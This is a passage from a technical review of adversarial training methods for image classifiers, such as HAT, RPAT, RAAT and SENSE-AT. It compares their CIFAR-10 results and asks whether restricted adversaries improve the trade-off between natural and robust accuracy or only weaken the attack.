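HAT keeps the usual attack and adds a "helper" image that lies twice as far from the original in the same direction. If the attack raises a pixel value from 100 to 108, the helper has the value 116. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, give the loss for each image as

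$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+2(x'-x)),\,g(x')\big).$$

The first two terms are those of TRADES, where λ is the weight on robustness. In the third term, g is a network already trained in the ordinary way on unaltered images, and γ is the weight on the helper. The helper's label is g's prediction on the attacked image x′.

Suppose the attack shifts an image of a dog slightly towards a cat, and g classifies the attacked image as a cat. The second term still trains the model to classify that image as a dog, while the third trains it to classify the helper as a cat. The boundary should then settle between ε and 2ε from the original instead of moving farther out. If g still predicts a dog, the helper is also labeled a dog, and the third term doesn't stop the boundary from moving farther out.

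HAT therefore restricts the region beyond the attacker's limit. Inside the limit, the attacker is as free as in TRADES, and an image whose true class changes there still has the original prediction as its target. The helper's label comes from an ordinary network, g, rather than the current model, which avoids the circularity of FAT and MMA. But ordinary networks change their predictions in response to noise that people can hardly see. If g mistakes the attacked image for a cat, HAT trains the model as if the boundary should be near, whether or not a person would agree.

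Yang and colleagues retrained HAT and several rivals on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, three times each, and reported the averages.

| Method | Natural accuracy | Twenty-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.02 | 57.50 | 53.98 |
| TRADES | 85.86 | 56.79 | 54.31 |
| HAT | 86.98 | 56.81 | 54.63 |
| ARoW | 87.65 | 58.38 | 55.15 |

Adding HAT's helper to TRADES raises natural accuracy by 1.1 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 points. Compared with PGD training, HAT has the same natural accuracy and is only 0.65 points more robust under AutoAttack. The benefit also varies with the dataset. On CIFAR-100, HAT had lower natural accuracy than TRADES (60.42% versus 62.23%) and slightly higher AutoAttack accuracy (29.42% versus 29.07%).

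ARoW, Yang and colleagues' own method, has the best figures in the table and takes nearly the opposite approach to the restricted adversaries. It multiplies the robustness term of TRADES by twice the total probability that the model assigns to wrong classes on the attacked image. The factor is 1.8 if the attack lowers the correct class's probability to 0.1, but only 0.2 if that probability stays at 0.9. Training therefore gives more weight to the images that FAT and SENSE-AT attack less. ARoW also uses slightly softened labels for the unaltered images, so the weighting may not explain the whole gain. Even so, the result shows that natural accuracy can be raised over TRADES without weakening the attacker.

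### Two recent approaches to images near the boundary

Researchers still disagree about how to train on images close to the decision boundary. MMA reduces the perturbation on these images, while ARoW increases their weight. Two papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the problem is the usual training target, because the model must respond to an altered image exactly as it does to the original.

In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) measured how much an attack changed the class scores of a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10. The scores changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that training has already made the network too insensitive to the difficult images, and that the real problem is a boundary too close to them. A simpler explanation is that an image near the boundary needs only a small change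 in its scores to cross it, so the successful attacks will include many small changes even if training has treated every image alike.

Their method, RPAT, leaves the attack at its full strength and adds a penalty on how the scores change along the way. Let z be the list of class scores and x_m the image halfway between the original x and the attacked image x′. With Wang and Liu's default setting, the penalty is proportional to

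$$\left\| z(x_m)-\frac{z(x)+z(x')}{2}\right\|^2 .$$

If the correct class has a score of 6 on the original image and 2 on the attacked one, the penalty pulls the score at the halfway point towards 4. The scores should then change steadily towards the boundary instead of staying flat and dropping suddenly. But the penalty is also zero if the scores don't change at all, so it favours linear change without requiring the scores to change. That differs from Wang and Liu's explanation of why the method should work, though a smoother response may still help.

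Wang and colleagues turned their finding about weak attacks near the boundary into a method called Robust Alignment adversarial training (RAAT). RAAT first attacks each correctly classified image at 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. If this fools the model, RAAT trains on the weakly attacked image. Otherwise, it uses a full attack at 8/255. Wang and colleagues leave open how to treat misclassified images. One option is to train on them unaltered, as MMA does.

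RAAT also makes two randomly transformed copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the results. It trains the model so that its prediction on this blend matches the same blend of its predictions on the two unattacked copies. Wang and colleagues want the model's internal response to change along with the perturbation as long as the label stays the same. However, the target uses only predictions on unattacked copies, so this term penalizes changes that the attack causes. If the blend consists entirely of one copy, the term penalizes any difference between the predictions before and after the attack, much as TRADES does. In their formal definition, the blended images come from attacks at the full limit, even for images near the boundary, so RAAT weakens the attack in only part of the training on those images.

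The two papers report identical figures for their four baselines on ResNet-18, so their results are easy to compare. MART puts more weight on misclassified images, and Consistency-AT trains the model to make similar predictions on two attacked copies of an image. RAAT++ is a version of RAAT based on MART.

| Training | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92 | 46.74 |
| PGD with RPAT | 83.20 | 48.00 |
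| RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 |
| TRADES | 79.67 | 47.62 |
| TRADES with RPAT | 80.02 | 47.47 |
| MART | 77.93 | 46.70 |
| MART with RPAT | 75.44 | 47.03 |
| RAAT++ | 79.70 | 47.50 |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42 | 47.72 |
| Consistency-AT with RPAT | 84.12 | 48.98 |

RPAT improves both natural accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack when added to PGD training or Consistency-AT. It changes little with TRADES, and with MART it lowers natural accuracy by 2.5 points while raising accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3. RAAT improves on PGD training by 0.8 points in natural accuracy and 1.2 under AutoAttack, and RAAT++ improves on MART by 1.8 and 0.8 points respectively. Consistency-AT with RPAT, the older method, still scores higher than RAAT on both measures.

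Both groups also added their methods to ReBAT, a stronger baseline that averages the parameters during training. On PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, ReBAT has 82.09% natural accuracy and 50.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. Wang and Liu report 82.63% and 51.00% for RPAT, and Wang and colleagues report 82.76% and 51.65% for RAAT. The later RAAT paper lists RPAT at 82.27% and 50.75%, so RAAT's lead looks larger there than it is against Wang and Liu's own figures. On WideResNet-34-10, RPAT raised natural accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2 points.

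Neither method accounts for whether a perturbation changes an image's true class. RPAT applies the same penalty to every image and keeps the original label throughout the perturbation set. RAAT tests the current model to decide which images to attack weakly, using a change of less than one brightness level, which could hardly alter what a picture shows. If an image fails this test, the model has learned it badly, and even a full attack at 8/255 would usually leave its true class unchanged. Any benefit from weakening the attack on such images must therefore come from making them easier to learn, not from removing wrong labels.

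## Whether restricted adversaries improve the trade-off or only attack less

Training against a restricted adversary usually gives a model higher natural accuracy and lower robust accuracy than training against a worst-case adversary with the same ε. Training at a smaller ε has the same effect, so the restriction itself helps only if it gives a better trade-off than simply weakening the attack.

Let N(ε) be the natural accuracy of a model trained with plain PGD at a limit ε, and R(ε) its robust accuracy at 8/255. Only the training limit varies, and the test limit stays at 8/255. A restricted method with natural accuracy n and robust accuracy r improves the trade-off if

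$$r>R(\varepsilon)\quad\text{at the }\varepsilon\text{ for which }N(\varepsilon)=n.$$

A few baseline models are enough, because a designer can combine any two by picking one at random for each image. The expected natural accuracy is the weighted average of the two. If the attacker has to alter the image before the random choice, the expected robust accuracy is at least the weighted average, since one alteration can't do more harm than separate alterations aimed at each model. A useful method therefore has to lie above the straight line between any two baselines on a plot of robust accuracy against natural accuracy.

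Comparisons between adversaries must also use the same network, training data and stopping rule, because these can matter as much as the adversary. Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network ten times with plain PGD in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). Natural accuracy was 84.85% with a spread of 1.20 points, so a one-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence that one adversary is better. Averaging the parameters during training raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points, slightly more than the 1.11 points gained by switching to TRADES. They also kept the parameters that did best on separate validation images, since robust accuracy can fall if training continues too long.

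### Kim and Wang's comparison

Kim and Wang compared their method, SENSE-AT, with four others on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under two attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The PGD attack took 100 steps and restarted from five random points.

| Method | Natural accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENSE-AT | 90.96 | 65.52 | 49.14 |
| IAAT | 89.55 | 62.20 | 50.04 |
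| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59 | 60.37 | 43.90 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 60.87 | 55.40 |
| MART | 83.62 | 61.61 | 55.81 |

SENSE-AT has the highest natural accuracy, six points above TRADES, but its PGD accuracy is 6.3 points lower. IAAT, which adjusts ε for each image, shows a similar trade-off. MMA has lower natural and PGD accuracy than either SENSE-AT or IAAT, although its published models seem to use a much narrower network than the others.

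Kim and Wang also used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, but its results are not informative. Every model's accuracy under DeepFool was within half a point of its natural accuracy, except MMA's, which was 89.60%, a point above its natural accuracy. Robust accuracy can't exceed natural accuracy, because the perturbation set includes the unaltered image.

The results for different thresholds are another reason to doubt the PGD figures. SENSE-AT stops an attack when the probability of the correct class falls below c, so a lower c allows stronger attacks in training and should make the model more robust. Yet when Kim and Wang raised c from 0.1 to 0.7, accuracy under PGD rose from 44.70% to 49.40%, and natural accuracy rose too. The weaker training attack may have made the images easier to learn, and the runs also differed in length. But PGD might instead have missed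 more of the harmful alterations at the higher threshold.

SENSE-AT compares better with TRADES when the attacker can't see the model. Kim and Wang computed PGD attacks on each of the five models and tried them on the other four. Accuracy under these transferred attacks averaged 68.5% for SENSE-AT and 69.4% for TRADES, a difference of only about one point, while SENSE-AT's natural accuracy was six points higher. This threat model is much weaker than the usual one, and an attacker who could query the model would probably reduce accuracy further.

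### The missing baseline

Kim and Wang's table has no plain PGD models trained at smaller limits, but other papers report approximate substitutes. The table compares three CIFAR-10 models with almost identical natural accuracy, all tested at 8/255.

| Model | Network | Extra images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD at 4/255, Hou and Liu | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 90.91 | 39.79 | PGD, 20 steps |
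| SENSE-AT, Kim and Wang | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 90.96 | 49.14 | PGD, 100 steps, five restarts |
| Plain PGD at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 | 90.93 | 58.41 | Two attacks from AutoAttack and a third |

SENSE-AT is more than nine points ahead of the model trained at 4/255, even under a stronger test. This lead may not show that the sensible adversary improves the trade-off, because SENSE-AT also used a deeper network and trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 200, and Hou and Liu's baselines are weak. Their plain model trained at 8/255 has 86.40% natural accuracy and 45.09% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. Yang and colleagues, who proposed ARoW, got 87.02% and 57.50% from plain PGD training at the same limit with the network design that SENSE-AT uses. The two worst-case models differ by 12 points under attack, which is more than SENSE-AT's lead.

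We can estimate what plain training at a smaller limit might achieve with the better baseline. In Hou and Liu's experiment, lowering ε from 8/255 to 4/255 raised natural accuracy by 4.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 5.3, a loss of about 1.2 points for each point gained. At that rate, Yang and colleagues' network would match SENSE-AT's natural accuracy with a PGD accuracy of about 53%. Judging by its effect on TRADES, Kim and Wang's longer attack would probably lower this by about a point, which would still leave it above SENSE-AT's 49.14%. This estimate shows that the conclusion depends on the baseline, but because it is an extrapolation and not a result from a trained model, it doesn't show that SENSE-AT fails the comparison.

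Gowal and colleagues tested more carefully how much ε alone can explain. They raised ε slightly in plain PGD training and compared the results with TRADES, using the same network and test throughout.

| Training | Training ε | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| PGD | 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 90.16 | 58.72 |
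| PGD | 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 89.39 | 58.77 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |

Without extra images, PGD training at 9.6/255 nearly equals TRADES in robust accuracy and is almost a point ahead in natural accuracy. With extra images, TRADES is 0.7 points ahead in robust accuracy and a point behind in natural accuracy. Changing ε by a fifth can therefore make as much difference as switching between two well-known methods. Hou and Liu cite this study as evidence that plain training can match redesigned methods when only its perturbation limit is changed. However, Gowal and colleagues only raised ε, so they didn't test the smaller limits that matter for a method with unusually high natural accuracy.

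TRADES with a reduced β is an easier baseline to beat than plain adversarial training at a smaller ε. Hou and Liu trained a ResNet-18 using TRADES with a low β and got 91.49% natural accuracy but only 3.31% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Plain adversarial training of the same network at 2/255 gave 91.11% natural and 28.68% robust accuracy. A low β did much better in the original TRADES experiments, at 91.31% natural and 26.53% robust accuracy, but this was still no better than training at the smaller limit. A restricted method that beats TRADES with a reduced β, as friendly adversarial training (FAT) did, may therefore still lose to plain adversarial training at a smaller ε.

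### Testing the models with stronger attacks

Most published results for restricted adversaries were measured with PGD. Croce and Hein re-tested an earlier sensible model by Kim and Wang (2020) and an MMA model with a cap of 32/255. The table compares them with two models trained against worst-case adversaries. The second column gives the robust accuracy that the original papers reported.

| Model | Published | Cross-entropy attack | Square Attack | DLR attack, no target | DLR attack, nine targets | AutoAttack |
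|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 46.03 | 44.28 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 56.43 | 55.28 | 59.43 | 54.04 | 53.10 | 53.08 |
| MMA | 47.18 | 50.12 | 55.53 | 50.26 | 41.74 | 41.44 |
| Early sensible model | 57.23 | 56.64 | 61.30 | 48.41 | 35.93 | 34.22 |

Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was about three points lower than published for the two worst-case models, 5.7 points lower for MMA and 23 points lower for the sensible model. In the published figures, the sensible model was more robust than TRADES and had higher natural accuracy (91.51% against 84.92%). Under AutoAttack, it was almost 19 points less robust than TRADES.

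The differences between the columns help to explain how a model can resist PGD and still fail. The first attack maximizes cross-entropy. Write z_i for the score of class i and p_i for its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is

$$\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big).$$

PGD weights the direction towards each wrong class by that class's current probability. Suppose the model gives a picture of a ship probabilities of 0.90 for ship, 0.09 for airplane and 0.002 for truck. The airplane direction gets 45 times as much weight as the truck direction. If no allowed alteration can change the prediction to airplane but one can change it to truck, PGD may use all its steps moving towards airplane. A targeted attack tries truck separately and finds the alteration.

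The DLR loss, short for "difference of logits ratio", also removes the effect of very confident predictions. It is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class has a score of 9 and the next two have 6 and 4, the DLR loss is −3/5, or −0.6. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves this value unchanged, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would vanish.

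Replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered the sensible model's accuracy by about eight points, although the DLR attack also used more random restarts. Trying nine target classes lowered it by another 12.5 points. Targeting lowered accuracy by 8.5 points for MMA, but by less than two for the two worst-case models. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found fewer failures than PGD, so adding it to the original test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

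Croce and Hein also found that ordinary PGD on the sensible model worked best with a step of 2ε. Such a step sends each pixel value to one end of its allowed range, so the attack resembles a random search guided by the gradient. They think models of this kind probably have a loss surface on which normal gradient steps work badly. This fits the way SENSE-AT trains, since a model can have a low training loss if its probabilities fall too steeply for the program to stop the attack near the threshold. No experiment has established that this caused the failure.

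Models trained against an unrestricted adversary can also be much less accurate under stronger attacks than under PGD. Yang and colleagues tested GAIR-AT, which gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. It had the highest accuracy of their six methods under twenty-step PGD, 67.27%, and the lowest under AutoAttack, 46.41%. The accuracy of a large MART model trained by Gowal and colleagues fell from 71.08% under PGD to 60.63% under stronger attacks. A large drop makes the PGD comparison unreliable, but it doesn't by itself show that a method used a restricted adversary.

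The 2022 SENSE-AT model differs from the 2020 model that Croce and Hein tested, and its PGD accuracy of 49.14% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. If stronger attacks lowered that figure by three points, as they did for TRADES, SENSE-AT would remain a serious option for a designer who needs 91% natural accuracy. If they lowered it by as much as they did for the 2020 model, it would fall below 30%.

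### Comparisons that use AutoAttack

The early sensible model is still better than a random choice between existing models. Randomly using TRADES for about a third of images and an ordinary network for the rest would match the sensible model's natural accuracy of 91.51%, but would guarantee a robust accuracy of only about 18%, compared with the sensible model's 34.22%. It is harder to tell whether the sensible model would beat plain training at a smaller limit. Compared with TRADES, it loses 2.9 points of robust accuracy for each point of natural accuracy gained. In Hou and Liu's PGD tests on a WideResNet, lowering ε from 8/255 to 4/255 reduced robust accuracy by 1.2 points for each point of natural accuracy gained, but lowering it again to 2/255 reduced it by about five.

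The evidence against MMA is clearer. The re-tested MMA model has 84.36% natural accuracy and 41.44% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Ding and colleagues' own plain PGD model at 8/255 had 85.14% natural accuracy and 46.47% robust accuracy in their experiments. If AutoAttack lowered that model's robust accuracy by three points, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' network, plain training would be ahead on both measures without reducing ε.

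FAT loses less of its reported robustness under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists a FAT model with 84.52% natural accuracy and 53.51% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its natural accuracy suggests that this is the version based on TRADES and trained at 16/255, for which the original paper reported 57.12% under PGD. The drop of 3.6 points is normal for adversarial training. But the TRADES model has 84.92% natural accuracy and 53.08% under AutoAttack, so the two have nearly the same trade-off.

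The experiments by Addepalli and colleagues are more favourable to FAT, which gained 3.2 points of natural accuracy over PGD training and lost only 0.4 points under AutoAttack. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 results suggest that getting the same gain from a smaller ε would have lowered robust accuracy by nearly five points. This is the best evidence that stopping an attack early can improve the trade-off as well as weaken the attack, though Addepalli and colleagues didn't train the smaller-ε models needed to settle the question.

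The benefit need not come from avoiding perturbations that change an image's true label. Gowal and colleagues trained a plain model with an attack that maximized the change in the prediction instead of the loss on the true label. The attack still used the full perturbation set at 8/255. Natural accuracy rose from 84.85% to 88.21%, while robust accuracy under their strong attacks fell from 50.80% to 48.53%, a loss of only 0.7 points for each point gained. When the model already misclassifies an image, this attack moves the prediction away from the wrong answer, possibly towards the right one. It therefore puts less pressure on difficult images, much as FAT and SENSE-AT do, regardless of what those images show.

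Two other methods on the leaderboard allow comparisons with the same network. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) can be compared with *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), because both include a small network trained with a million artificial images.

| Method | Network | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-aligned training | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.32 | 58.04 |
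| AWP | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36 | 56.17 |
| HAT, artificial images | PreActResNet-18 | 86.86 | 57.09 |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation*, artificial images | PreActResNet-18 | 83.53 | 56.66 |

Oracle-aligned training is more robust than AWP at the same natural accuracy, so it improves the trade-off at 8/255, though not all of the improvement comes from the restriction. HAT has 3.3 points more natural accuracy than its reference model and slightly higher robust accuracy. With a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the natural-accuracy advantage shrinks to 0.8 points (88.16% against 87.33%). Because HAT doesn't restrict the attacker within ε, its success is not evidence that weaker attacks improve the trade-off.

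### What the leading models train against

The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench uses an unrestricted adversary. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it using the TRADES loss with a weight β of 5 and ten attack steps that could move anywhere within the 8/255 limit. It reaches 93.68% natural accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, which are 8.8 and 20.6 points higher than the original TRADES model. That model used the same kind of adversary and almost the same limit, so these gains didn't require restricting the adversary.

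The restricted methods rank lower on the leaderboard. HAT's best entry is 21st out of 99, oracle-aligned training is 39th, FAT is 64th, MMA is 84th and the early sensible model is 91st. These ranks are weak evidence about the adversaries, because the leader trained on 300 million distinct synthetic images and most of these methods trained only on CIFAR-10. A restricted adversary might also help at that scale, but it would have to improve on a model that already has high natural accuracy.

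Extra data can change the comparison substantially. With extra data, HAT reaches 91.47% natural accuracy and 62.83% robust accuracy on a WideResNet-34-10. The early sensible model, which uses the same network design without extra data, has almost the same natural accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 28.6 points lower.

Designers can also raise natural accuracy without changing the adversary, by combining an accurate classifier with a robust one. An entry called MixedNUTS does this and reaches 95.19% natural accuracy, with a lowest known robust accuracy of 69.71%. A single robust network with the same design as MixedNUTS's robust part, trained with the same number of artificial images, reaches 93.25% natural and 70.69% robust accuracy. The combination therefore gains almost two points of natural accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy, but it needs a second network.

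AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of models with unusual designs. The robust accuracy of one RobustBench entry, which contains a neural differential equation, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluators added attacks computed on the network it was based on. RobustBench therefore treats attacks designed for a particular model as a complement to AutoAttack. If a restricted adversary appears to improve the trade-off, the trained model should also be tested with an attack designed for it, especially if its accuracy is much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack.

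### Whether the test penalizes correct answers

A defender of restricted adversaries could reply that a test at a fixed ε is unfair, because when a perturbation changes an input's true label, the test counts the correct new prediction as an error. Kim and Wang call a model's vulnerability near the border between classes "reasonable gullibility". On this view, some of the robust accuracy that their model gives up was not desirable.

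On CIFAR-10, label changes explain too few errors to account for the largest differences. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that AutoAttack had made 727 test images invalid when attacking their model, of which only about 280 clearly showed a new class. The early sensible model is wrong under AutoAttack on 1,886 more images than TRADES. Excusing 727 of its errors and none of those made by TRADES would still leave a difference of 1,159 images. The number to excuse could be larger, since an attack on a model that followed human judgement would search for alterations that change people's labels, but someone would have to show that the additional images had changed class.

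Excluding images whose true label has changed would help a model trained against a worst-case adversary as well as the restricted model, because it too is marked wrong when its prediction changes with the true label. Removing such images raised the leading model's robust accuracy by almost six points.

Testing at a smaller ε gives another check, because fewer perturbations of that size can change what an image shows. If MMA lost to TRADES at 8/255 mainly because it followed changed labels, it should at least match TRADES at 4/255, particularly since it starts with higher natural accuracy. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the MMA model with a cap of 12/255 trailed TRADES by 9.5 points at 8/255 and by three points at 4/255. Some of the gap would disappear at a smaller limit whatever its cause, but the remaining three points are hard to explain by changed labels.

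Bartoldson and colleagues propose changing the test so that attacks may produce only images that keep their original label. This would answer the objection, but the test would need a way to determine the correct label without relying on the model itself. People could label the altered images on which a restricted model and a worst-case model disagree, which would show directly how often the restricted model's changed prediction was correct.

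The objection is much stronger on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where a classifier that agreed with people could score at most about 74%. But SENSE-AT scores much higher than that under PGD, which suggests that it too keeps the original label on perturbed images that people would label differently, so it doesn't behave as the objection assumes.
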